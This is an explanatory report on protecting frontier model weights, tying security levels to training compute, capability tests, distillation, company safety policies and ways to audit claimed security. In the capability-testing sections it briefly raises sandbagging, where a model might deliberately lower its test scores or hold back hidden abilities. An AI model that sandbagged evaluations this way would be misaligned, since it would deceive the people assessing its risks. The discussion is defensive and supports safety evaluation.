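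The invented run can avoid the problem because one large data centre can supply the power it needs, about 39 megawatts assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. Much larger runs are more likely to need several sites, and they also need the strictest isolation under the illustrative table. If a company can't fit such a run into one site, it has to accept weaker isolation, train more slowly or make the run smaller. It should make that choice when it plans the buildings.

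### Dividing the work with a cloud provider

Many developers rent their chips, so another company controls the building and much of the equipment. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for these providers: securing the infrastructure, keeping records of how much compute customers use, verifying what customers report, and restricting customers who break the rules. The paper would apply the same expectations to a company that supplies its own chips, so a developer couldn't avoid them by calling its use internal.

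Heim and colleagues think a provider, which already has records of chip use, could probably also tell training from ordinary use of a finished model. But the provider can't see the customer's training data or tests without access to the customer's code and data.

This is enough for a useful second check on compute. At their theoretical top speed, the invented run's 28,000 chips would pass 10^26 FLOP on day 42. A provider that had agreed to supply only SL3 could call then to ask about the plan, long before the real total reached that figure. The call might be unnecessary, but it would take little effort.

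The two companies also have to protect themselves from each other. Guo and Tomlinson describe a "trust dilemma" in which the model's owner worries about theft or sabotage, the provider about malicious code from customers, and the users about their data. Sealed computing hardware can ease this by preventing the provider's staff from reading the weights, and a contract should cover the remaining concerns.

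| Task | Developer | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Estimates the total and reports changes | Compares the plan with the chips and hours used |
| Building | Sets the required level and inspects the site | Controls entry and checks equipment |
| Access to weights | Holds the keys and approves each user | Has no keys |
| Remote maintenance | Approves work on the machines that hold weights | Isolates the maintenance network and records each session |
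| Old disks and chips | Keeps the register of copies | Clears or destroys parts before they leave |
| Suspected theft | Can stop the run and makes any legal reports | Disconnects the cluster and preserves the logs |

Developers can easily overlook the small controllers in servers that let administrators restart or update the machines remotely. These controllers work independently of the main operating system, so a developer could secure all its own software and still lose the weights through a controller that the provider manages. RAND therefore requires a supplier whose staff or services could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the developer. At SL4, RAND also calls for the developer's machines to be kept in at least a separate room.

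The companies should also agree in advance who can stop the run. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the value of lost computing time makes it harder to decide how to contain an attack. If the night engineer has to justify a loss of $1.3 million a day before disconnecting the cluster, an intruder may get several extra hours.

### The invented run's timetable

This timetable assumes that the developer rents a specially prepared site. The lead times are illustrative.

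| Time | What the developer knows about compute | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 30 months before | A forecast of how its runs will grow | Agrees the site and building design, and asks for secure chips |
| 18 months before | The same forecast, updated | Recruits security staff and begins replacing unsuitable software |
| 12 months before | An upper limit from the chips on order | Signs the provider's contract and begins vetting staff |
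| 6 months before | Probably above 10^26 FLOP | Commits to SL4 and rehearses working in isolation |
| 3 months before | About 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP | Makes the legal filings, tests sample chips and installs the output cap |
| 5 weeks before | A better figure from trial runs | Has outside testers attack the site and try to remove the dummy file |
| 1 week before | The final forecast | Holds the approval gate |
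| Day 1 | Compute used so far, updated daily | Starts training and compares the stored copies with the register each week |
| Day 100 | A measured total for pre-training | Deletes surplus checkpoints and approves the plan for post-training |
| Day 220 | A measured total for the run | Approves each copy for customer service and deletes the rest |

One version of this run started at SL3 because its developer planned only 30 trillion tokens and little post-training. On day 60 the developer decides to extend the run, which will take it past 10^26 FLOP on day 117. SL4 should be working by day 90 if possible.

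In 30 days, the developer can shorten the list of people with access, install slower cables and repeat the tests, but it can't hire and vet dozens of security specialists, replace its training software or obtain different chips. The upgrade is realistic only if the site already met most of SL4 and the developer had left some measures switched off. If the upgrade took six months instead, SL4 would be ready on about day 243, and the run would have to stop for 126 days from day 117. The idle chips would cost nearly $170 million, more than all of pre-training.

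The developer would do better to finish the 30 trillion tokens on day 75, store the checkpoint offline and resume once SL4 is ready. Better still, it could have asked at the first gate whether the team might want to extend training, and placed the run at a site that could reach SL4 quickly.

### Early signs of failure

Protections often weaken gradually while a run continues, so the developer should look for small discrepancies:

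- **Untracked copies.** If the register lists 16 checkpoints of 28 terabytes, they should fill 448 terabytes. If the disks hold 600, someone needs to explain the difference.
- **Temporary exceptions that become permanent.** A second renewal should need the same signatures as the launch.
- **A growing access list.** People change teams but keep their permissions, or a whole group gets access because one member needed it.
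- **Automatic approvals.** If reviewers accept every request within a minute, they probably aren't reading them.
- **An outdated estimate.** The team has added data or extended reinforcement learning, but the compute total hasn't changed.
- **Missing logs.** A gap may be a harmless fault, but an intruder would also want one.
- **Workarounds.** Engineers who move files by an unofficial route usually do so because the official one is too slow. The developer should close the unofficial route and speed up the official one, or they will find another.

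## When compute misjudges a model, and how capability tests correct it

A developer that bases a model's security on its training compute will sometimes protect a harmless model too heavily or a dangerous one too lightly. How often this happens depends on how well compute predicts danger, which researchers have debated since governments adopted compute thresholds.

### Hooker's case against compute thresholds

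In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker concluded that the compute thresholds then in use were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She was writing about regulation, but most of her arguments also apply to a developer's security.

Hooker points out that small models have repeatedly outperformed larger ones. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best scores among those with up to 13 billion weights rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion weights, easily beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Hooker credits better data, better training methods and additions such as search tools, many of which need little or no training compute. A new architecture could change the relationship between compute and performance again, as the transformer (the design behind today's language models) did.

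These comparisons count weights, but compute also depends on the amount of training data. A model with 8 billion weights takes as much compute to train as one with 176 billion if it trains on 22 times as many tokens. The leaderboard is therefore good evidence that the number of weights is a poor guide to ability, but weaker evidence that compute is.

Her argument about prediction is harder to answer. Scaling laws reliably predict only pre-training loss, and researchers often derive them from fewer than 100 models. Some abilities, such as writing code, have improved predictably with compute, but others erratically. Lawmakers never explained why they chose thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

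Hooker also notes that danger comes from whole systems, which may combine several models with tools, while a compute threshold applies to one model at a time. Compute also doesn't indicate whether a model has had safety training. That matters less for theft, because a thief can remove the safety training.

Hooker proposes that regulators drop fixed thresholds and instead examine the top 5% to 10% of models each year, ranked by an index of several risk measures. She compares this with the EU's poverty line, which moves with median income.

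### Heim and Koessler's reply

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure, citing Hooker, but object that her essay "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for. As a first filter, a compute threshold only has to pick out models for a closer look. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses a similar approach. It checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and carries out a fuller risk assessment only if it does.

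They add that compute is hard to game. With a given design and training method, a developer can't use less compute without making the model weaker, but it may be able to lower the model's test score without removing the ability being tested. They also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, if at all.

For security, the best point in this reply is that Hooker's index would include test results, and before a training run there is no model to test. Her method suits a regulator auditing finished models much better than a developer preparing its servers for a run.

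But Heim and Koessler mainly defend thresholds that trigger inexpensive steps, and SL4 is expensive. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues that a crude measure is good enough for requiring developers to register large models, which has little downside, but that limits on how they may use a model need a careful cost-benefit analysis. Strong security falls between the two, because it costs a lot but the developer can later relax it.

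Events since 2024 have supported Hooker's view that compute can badly misjudge a model's capability. Some Claude models advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, while Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26, so a fivefold difference in compute is no longer enough to tell which of two models is more capable. Heim and Koessler's expectation of gradual change also looks doubtful. When they wrote, post-training usually added about 1% to a model's compute, but within two years it made up most of the total for some models.

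However, nobody has found a better measure that is available as early. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes researchers as still divided over whether to use compute thresholds, avoid them or combine them with measures closer to risk. One option it raises is a threshold based on both compute and test results.

### Sources of error

**Better algorithms.** Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months. At that pace, a run a tenth the size of the invented one could match it after about 27 months, and a run a hundredth the size could match it after almost four and a half years. Very large differences in compute therefore remain informative for models trained from scratch. The estimate stops at 2023, before reasoning models, and the pace may have changed since. It is also an average, so a company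 with an unpublished method could be well ahead of it.

Reinforcement learning works best where software can score the answers, as in mathematics and programming. A developer can so greatly improve one potentially dangerous ability, such as finding software flaws, without making the model much better at everything else. Counting the compute for this phase corrects the total but doesn't show which ability the compute improved.

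**Extra computation during use.** Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^26 by reasoning for longer or making many attempts. The figures illustrate the idea and don't come from an experiment, but simple arithmetic shows why repeated attempts help. If a model solves a problem in 1% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is:

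1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

A capability test that gives a model one attempt at each task can seriously underestimate what a patient thief could do with it. At 20,000 tokens per attempt and half a cent per thousand tokens, 300 attempts at a task would cost the thief about $30. Repeated attempts help most when the thief can easily recognise a correct answer, and they may all fail for the same reason.

Hooker found that a protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded the lower American threshold for biological models sixfold without clearly posing more risk than earlier models. The threshold could also miss a risky model, because a developer could avoid it by keeping biological data below half of the total.

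### Copying abilities through a public service

Distillation can produce the largest errors, because a small model can acquire abilities that another company spent far more compute to develop. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

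According to the agencies, these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, in millions of exchanges spread over many accounts and resellers to avoid detection. The agencies consider distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and believe that the Chinese government probably knew about it. They say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained this way.

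Not all of the agencies' evidence is public. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek had distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and R1 came out early that year. They may have meant later versions. The Chinese Embassy in Washington denied similar accusations earlier in 2026, according to TechRadar. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that distillation is also common in legitimate research, and that American AI companies face lawsuits over their own use of other people's work.

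Fox News reported that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 16 billion tokens, or 64 gigabytes of text. A service that generates a trillion tokens a day produces that much in less than half an hour.

Protecting the weights doesn't prevent this, because the distiller doesn't need to copy them and receives only the text that the service exists to provide. Training on that text also takes little compute. A model with 32 billion active weights would need about 3 × 10^21 FLOP to process 16 billion tokens once, roughly 1/40,000 of the invented run's compute. The distiller still needs a capable pre-trained model to start from, but it may already have one or be able to download one.

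A developer has reasons to pay for SL4 even if rivals can learn from its model by distilling it. Outsiders normally can't distil a model that is still in training. The developer can also block a suspicious account, but not a thief who has the weights. And a distilled model may be good only at the tasks its makers asked about. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, as saying that such models "appear to match" American ones, which is a weaker claim than saying that they do.

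The agencies recommend that American companies look for unusual patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers. Altered answers could also mislead honest customers whom a company wrongly suspects.

If a developer distills a model it guards at SL4 by training a small model on its outputs, the small model should start at SL4 too, regardless of how much compute its own training uses. Capability tests can later show how much the small model learned.

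### Valuable secrets in small experiments

A run can also need protection because of what its developer learned from it, even if the resulting model is useless. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call such know-how "algorithmic insights". It includes ways to design and train a model, improve it after pre-training, and run it more efficiently.

Suppose a developer spends 10^22 FLOP on an experiment and discovers how to train models with half the usual compute. The experiment costs about $14,000 at the prices used for the invented run, and its weights need only SL1 under the illustrative table. But the discovery would save about $148 million on one run like the invented one, and the developer could use it on the next run too.

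The size of the weights doesn't protect ideas, because a thief can describe a good one in a sentence. Participants in the RAND workshop said that even the attention mechanism, the central idea of the transformer, could have leaked in a casual conversation at a party. Training with human feedback is another technique that a thief could have used in every later language model.

The developer therefore has to protect know-how according to its value. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest considering how easily someone could pass it on, how many people need it, where it is recorded, whether outsiders could infer it, how widely it applies, and how long it will stay useful. They don't say which ideas a company should keep secret.

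A simple way to estimate an idea's commercial value is to multiply the share of compute it saves by the cost of the runs that will use it before rivals catch up. An idea that saves 5% on $2 billion of planned training is worth about $100 million. This estimate leaves out ideas that make dangerous abilities easier to acquire, which may need protection even if they save nothing. If the experiment's weights would reveal the idea, the weights need the higher level of protection too.

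### Capability thresholds and effective compute

Compute can set the starting level for a model's weights, but the developer needs better evidence as training continues. Effective compute adjusts for improved methods:

effective compute = training compute × gain in efficiency since a reference model

Suppose small trial runs reach a given loss with a third of the compute that the developer's previous models needed. A planned run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP would then have an effective compute of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP relative to those models, and the developer could start the run at SL4 instead of SL3. If the developer has already lowered its thresholds to reflect the same improvement, it should use the run's actual compute, or it will count the improvement twice.

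An estimate of effective compute depends on how the developer measures performance. The same method might look three times as efficient when judged by loss and ten times as efficient on a programming test. Loss is easier to measure, but it misses much of what reinforcement learning adds. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend effective compute for companies' internal use, for example to choose which checkpoints to test, and advise regulators against using it for now.

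Koessler and colleagues prefer a capability threshold as the main trigger for extra measures. It avoids this conversion because it depends on whether the model can do something dangerous, but the tests for that can be unreliable. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the result, researchers disagree about which tests are adequate, and a company or the model itself might deliberately lower the model's score.

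| Measure | Earliest estimate | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Months before the run | Misses better methods and distillation | Starting level |
| Effective compute | A forecast from trial runs | Depends on the performance measure | Adjusting the start and timing the tests |
| Capability threshold | First useful checkpoint | Tests can miss abilities | Raising or relaxing protection |

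Loss tends to improve with each multiplication of compute, so a developer could test the model each time its training compute doubles. In the hypothetical run's 100 days of pre-training, the developer might test on days 13, 25, 50 and 100. During reinforcement learning, when particular abilities may improve quickly, the developer could test every two weeks.

The test score that triggers a security upgrade has to be lower than the score the developer considers dangerous. If an upgrade takes 60 days, the developer should start at least 60 days before it expects the model to reach the dangerous score. If the model improves faster than expected, the developer has to pause training.

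### When to raise protection and when to relax it

One credible warning should be enough to raise protection, whether it is a test result, a forecast, or the discovery that someone trained the model on a more capable model's outputs. The developer can restrict access the same day and investigate afterwards. If the warning proves false, the developer has lost some time and money.

Relaxing protection is riskier, because a developer that discovers its mistake after a theft can't undo the theft. It is also harder to justify from test results. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous, and its tests correctly clear 90% of harmless models.

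| Share of dangerous models the tests detect | Chance of danger if the model passes | Chance of danger if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9% | 77% |
| 40% | 22% | 63% |

In an earlier example, strict measures costing $60 million were worthwhile if the chance of danger exceeded 20%. Passing the better tests would justify dropping those measures, but passing the weaker tests would not. Failing either set is strong evidence of danger. Cheap measures that are worthwhile at a 1% chance of danger should stay whichever tests are used and whether or not the model passes.

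Even a long series of failed attempts can be misleading. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will fail 300 independent attempts in a row about 5% of the time. A thief who then made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Before relaxing protection, a developer should therefore have all of the following:

- Training has ended, including post-training, and any further training will reopen the decision.
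- Testers have tried as hard as a capable thief would. They have removed the safety training, fine-tuned the model on relevant tasks, and given it tools and many attempts.
- They have looked for hidden abilities. If a little fine-tuning produces a sudden jump in the score, the model may have been holding back.
- The results are far enough below the danger level to allow for better post-training methods later.
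- An outside team has repeated the most important tests.
- The company has considered other reasons to steal the weights, including their commercial value and the methods they might reveal.

The developer should also compare the remaining risk only with costs it can still avoid. By the end of a run, it has already paid for the building and special hardware, so relaxing security mainly saves staff time and lets people work faster. The benefit may therefore be smaller than the original budget suggests.

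### If the invented run proves harmless

The invented run starts at SL4. If the tests on day 100 find nothing dangerous, the developer should still keep SL4 in place, because 120 days of reinforcement learning could change the result.

In tests on day 220, the finished model is excellent at translation and customer service but no better at hacking or biology than models anyone can download. This is surprising, since Claude models trained with less compute have advanced the frontier, so the developer should first suspect that its tests are flawed. It could check whether the model is also mediocre at ordinary programming and science. If the model writes excellent software but seems unable to find simple flaws in it, the developer would need to investigate further.

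After six more weeks of testing, an outside team confirms the result. The developer can then move to SL3, perhaps first relaxing the rules that slow people down most, such as the 24-hour wait for changes to sensitive code. It shouldn't go lower, because the model still has commercial value and criminals might want to sell it. The pre-trained checkpoint needs separate tests before it leaves SL4, since a thief could give it different post-training. The know-how behind the run keeps its existing protection.

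The change also has to fit the company's legal duties. The EU's security requirement still applies unless the Commission accepts a rebuttal, and in California the company must still follow its published framework. If the company later plans more reinforcement learning, it must return the weights to SL4 before that training begins.

### If a run a tenth its size proves dangerous

Suppose the same company trains a model with 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, using 2,800 chips for the same 220 days. The run starts at SL3. On day 150, a test finds that the model can break into well-defended computer systems. Before the test, the company estimated a 5% chance that the model was dangerous. If its tests detect 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones, the result raises that chance to about 30%. A second positive result, from an independent test with the same error rates, would raise it to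 77%.

On the first day, without waiting for the second test, the company should pause training, take the weights offline, limit access to people who need it, and check the register for missing copies. It should also look for signs of earlier intrusion, because moving to SL4 would not undo an earlier theft.

The idle chips cost about $134,000 a day, so a 60-day pause to move the run to an SL4 site would cost about $8 million. If the theft of a dangerous model would cause $3 billion of harm, the pause is worthwhile even if it lowers the chance of theft by only 0.3 percentage points.

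The smaller model also needs a tighter output cap. If the company reduced the weights and the training data by the same factor, the model would take up about 1.3 terabytes instead of 4. Under the method used for the larger model, the yearly cap would fall from 5 gigabytes to about 1.6. If the cap stayed at 5 gigabytes, a thief could extract the smaller model in about a third of the time needed for the larger one.

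The company then has to reconsider its thresholds. Under the review rule, with a buffer of three, SL4 would now start at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, below the old SL3 threshold. That is a sensible emergency rule, but it could impose SL4 on many harmless runs. If the company can trace the dangerous ability to a particular kind of training, such as reinforcement learning on hacking tasks, it could require SL4 for every run that uses that training and restore the old compute threshold for the rest. It should first test whether similar models without that training lack the ability.

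## What AI companies do, and how to check it

Most large AI companies have published a policy on when they will protect a model's weights more strongly. They generally wait for a sign that the model can do something dangerous. They have used compute mainly to decide when to look for such signs, and no company promises a particular level of security for a particular amount of compute.

### What Anthropic promises

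Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, names three abilities that would make the theft of a model more dangerous:

- giving people with basic technical training serious help in making chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the few world-class experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind
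- doing the work of a large, top-tier research team, especially in AI

Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. For models that could help with either kind of weapon, it will keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, called ASL-3 (for "AI Safety Level"). For automated research, it plans ambitious projects on how to stop the best-resourced attackers. It also plans a central record of all critical AI development work, which AI would search for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. These projects don't commit Anthropic to a specific level of protection, so a model could become able to automate research while still under ASL-3.

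The industry recommendations are stricter. Anthropic thinks models that can help develop new weapons or automate research would probably need security roughly equal to SL4, but says it can't commit to this level on its own.

ASL-3 is a different standard from SL3, despite the similar name. SL3 should stop insiders, so a company can meet ASL-3 in full and still fall short of it. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, and any insider working for a state, from the threats ASL-3 must protect against. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. Anthropic argued that large numbers of people were more likely to obtain an unguarded model by getting around its safeguards than through theft, and that few employees could carry out a theft. But one thief who posted the weights online could give everyone an unguarded copy.

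Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had previously committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required measures in place before its models reached the next level of ability. It now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because if one careful company paused while the rest carried on, the least careful would determine the pace of development.

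For weight security, this argument depends on what a thief could get elsewhere. If three companies have equally capable models and weak defences, protecting one of them mostly sends the thief to the other two. But if one company is clearly ahead, only its weights would give the thief the new ability, so its rivals' weak defences don't justify weak defences of its own. Anthropic partly accepts this. It promises that if it has a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

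Other changes in 2026 made Anthropic easier to hold to account. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can request an outside review of the report. Until July, Anthropic promised the full report to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises it to at least 200 employees, which reduces the risk of a leak but leaves fewer people to spot a mistake.

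From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required a comprehensive assessment of a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of post-training improvements. The 2026 policy no longer gives compute a formal role and relies on the calendar and judgements about capability instead.

Suppose the developer of the invented run followed the fourfold rule, and its previous model had taken 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If its methods were unchanged, the assessment would be due at 8 × 10^25 FLOP, on day 84 of pre-training. If they were twice as efficient, it would be due on day 42. Either way, the weights would have been on the servers for weeks before the assessment could trigger any extra protection.

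### What other developers promise

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have similar policies. The table describes versions from 2025. Companies revise these policies often (Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026), so anyone who relies on one should record its date.

| Company and version | What triggers stronger security | Protection promised | Role of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
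| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or improving AI | A list of security controls, with no RAND level | In the 2023 version, tests at every doubling of effective compute |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Critical capability levels" for particular dangers | SL2 for help with weapons or hacking; SL3 or SL4 for speeding up or automating AI research | In the 2024 version, tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute |
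| Meta, February 2025 | A model that could uniquely enable a catastrophe | Access for a few experts, and protection from theft as far as is feasible and practicable | None stated |
| xAI, August 2025 | No capability trigger | Protection from motivated attackers who don't work for a state | None stated |

Google DeepMind's policy is the easiest to compare with RAND's scale because, since February 2025, it has recommended a security level for each ability. It recommends SL2 for models that could help with weapons, but SL2 does little against insiders, so this protection seems too weak for the danger. Google DeepMind also says that it may adopt its measures only if other developers do the same.

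xAI names an attacker, which gives an outside tester something definite to test. Its promise doesn't depend on test results either, so it should cover a run from the first day. However, it leaves out every attacker who works for a state. Meta's wording allows the company to decide that a measure costs too much. OpenAI's list includes strict access rules and outside audits, but without a named attacker nobody can tell how strong the controls have to be. For "Critical" models, OpenAI says it would halt development until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

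In China, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits. A model that crosses a yellow line needs tighter control, and one that crosses a red line should not be developed or deployed further until the risk is lower.

### Developers that publish their weights

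DeepSeek, Moonshot and several other leading Chinese companies let anyone download the weights of many of their models, as Meta did with its Llama models. A promise to guard those weights matters only until the company releases them.

Until it releases a model, a developer can still keep it private if tests show that it is dangerous, but only if nobody has already copied it. A thief might also take a version without safety training, or a larger model that the developer never intended to publish. If the developer in the invented run planned to release its model on day 220, the model would need the same protection until that day as one the developer planned to keep private.

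Publishing a model's weights also makes tampering a bigger concern than theft. Someone could alter a model on a download site so that it behaves dangerously, and thousands of people might then use the altered copy. The developer should publish a hash of each file so users can check that they have the original. An assessor should ask a developer of open models how it protects weights before release, how it decides whether to release them, and how users can detect an altered copy.

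### What reviewers found at OpenAI and Anthropic

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither fully met SL3. Reuters could not independently verify the report. *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic* (Georgakopoulos, 2026) adds that the concern extends to the companies' sensitive research data.

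Anthropic disputed the report's description of the assessments, saying RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That is a serious limitation. It could distort the rating in either direction, because reviewers who can't see inside a company may miss both good protections and broken ones.

Anthropic's August risk report supports part of the finding. According to Faisal, Anthropic said its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. Its safeguards don't aim to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several software flaws nobody else knows about. Anthropic added that no leading developer meets that standard and that it is investing heavily to do so.

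Few dispute that Anthropic is below SL4. Whether it meets SL3 is less certain, because the evidence comes from anonymous accounts of a review done from outside the company. It could plausibly fall short, since ASL-3 does not cover sophisticated insiders, while RAND's SL3 covers both insiders and criminal groups. There is less public evidence about OpenAI. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company met SL3, so a rating close to SL3 would suggest some progress.

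If the ratings are right, companies have already trained models above 10^26 FLOP with security below SL4, the level required in the illustrative table. The hypothetical developer would be claiming a level that neither of these two leading companies appears to have reached.

Data centre buildings may limit how quickly companies can improve security. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* described an outside study from 2025 that found weaknesses in the top data centres of the time and probably in the most advanced ones under construction. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the study, warned that companies could end up with dozens of sites that they can't upgrade to the necessary level of security.

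OpenAI and Anthropic have both been trying to strengthen their defences. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The reasons quoted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) were better security for the weights and better alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches human intentions. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision.

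Anthropic's delay is the closest known example of a company holding back a large run until its security improves. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. He called a six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The decision supports Heim and Koessler's view that security should come before training, though Anthropic has not tied it to a compute threshold. The company also hasn't announced which security level it must reach before training starts, so outsiders can't tell whether the delay achieved its purpose.

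### Scoring the policies

In December 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies. They took 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries and grouped them under four headings: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it reduces them, and who is responsible for decisions. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 52%.

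Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, said which model abilities would make them pause development, or searched systematically for unknown risks. Of these gaps, the lack of pause thresholds matters most for weight security, because a company without them has made no promise to stop if it finds its defences inadequate halfway through a run.

The scores measure what companies wrote, so a company with excellent security would score badly if its policy were short, and a detailed policy could score well even if the company's security were poor. Security is also only one part of the total. A score of 35% therefore doesn't correspond to any RAND level, and the difference between 30% and 35% may depend on how the scorers interpreted a few sentences. The study is most useful for finding promises that a company has left out. An assessor needs access to the company to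 check whether it keeps the promises it has made.

### How to judge a claimed level

An assessor should first make the company state its claim precisely, because "We are at SL3" could refer to the whole company, one data centre, or the servers that run a finished model. The claim should name the model, the sites, the date and every attacker the company excludes. The assessor can then go through RAND's measures for that level and ask for evidence of each one, or of a substitute that works as well.

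**Documents** are the natural starting point. They can show that the company has thought about each attack, assigned someone to deal with it and set aside money. They can also reveal a gap, for example if the rules let a single executive approve a new copy of the weights. But they can't show that people follow the rules. Public documents must leave out details that would help a thief, so the assessor needs the confidential versions.

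**Configuration checks** compare those rules with the system's actual settings. The assessor takes the list of accounts that can reach the weights directly from the access system and compares it with the current staff list. They also look for copies missing from the register and measure how much data crosses the boundary. The assessor should choose the day and repeat the check without warning, because settings can change within days.

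Anthropic's August report describes a gap in its classifiers, the software that blocks dangerous requests. The company failed to notice the gap for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. As a result, contractors held 133 million chats with the biological weapons filters switched off, according to a headline in The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap did not expose any weights, but a missing output cap could go unnoticed in the same way.

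**Outside penetration tests**, in which hired experts try to break in, give the clearest evidence when the experts succeed, because a single successful route to the weights disproves the company's security claim. Rao (2026) reports in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that people used Claude to break into ChatGPT in September 2026 as part of a bug-hunting programme. Real attackers will have the best AI tools available, so a company's testers should have them too.

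A failed test provides much less evidence. Five testers working for four weeks put in 20 person-weeks. That is about 15% of the roughly 130 person-weeks a crime syndicate would put into a three-month OC3 operation, and less than 0.4% of the more than 5,000 a leading state would put into an OC4 operation.

Repeating the test adds evidence only gradually. If each team had a 26% chance of breaking in, and the teams' results were independent, there would still be about a 5% chance that ten teams all failed. The assessor also has to check what the company allowed the testers to do. A test that excludes the cloud provider, the building or the company's staff can't support a claim that covers them.

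**Insider exercises** start from the access an employee already has. With the company's permission, a trusted employee tries to remove a dummy file, or asks a colleague to approve something that breaks the rules. The assessor records whether the system stops the attempt, whether anyone reports it and how long that takes. Only a few managers should know in advance. These exercises test the controls better than they test loyalty, because the employee isn't responding to the bribes, threats or grievances that might motivate a real thief.

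**Hardware attestation** can show that a machine started with the approved software, if the chip maker protected the keys that sign the attestation record. It can't show that the approved software has no flaws, or that no machine outside the system holds a copy of the weights. The assessor should ask for a record from every device. If someone had altered one of the invented run's 28,000 chips, a random sample of 300 would have only about a 1% chance of including it.

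**Incident records** show how the defences worked when something went wrong. The Next Web describes a second problem in Anthropic's August report. Contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic closed the route within a day of learning about it and contained the problem within 90 minutes, and nobody took any weights.

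Those 90 minutes are impressive, but the route had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. An assessor should therefore ask when the problem began, when the company noticed it, and when it ended. The delay before the company notices usually matters more than the delay afterwards, because an intruder can use all of it.

Records of this kind also depend on a company's honesty. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the August report because Anthropic had revealed alarming facts that it didn't have to disclose. If assessors marked a company down for every incident it reported, other companies would learn not to report theirs. Assessors should worry more about a large company with no recorded incidents than about one with a list of small, well-documented failures.

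### Why the absence of a known theft proves little

A company that says nobody has stolen its weights can honestly claim only that it knows of no theft, because copying the weights leaves the original in place.

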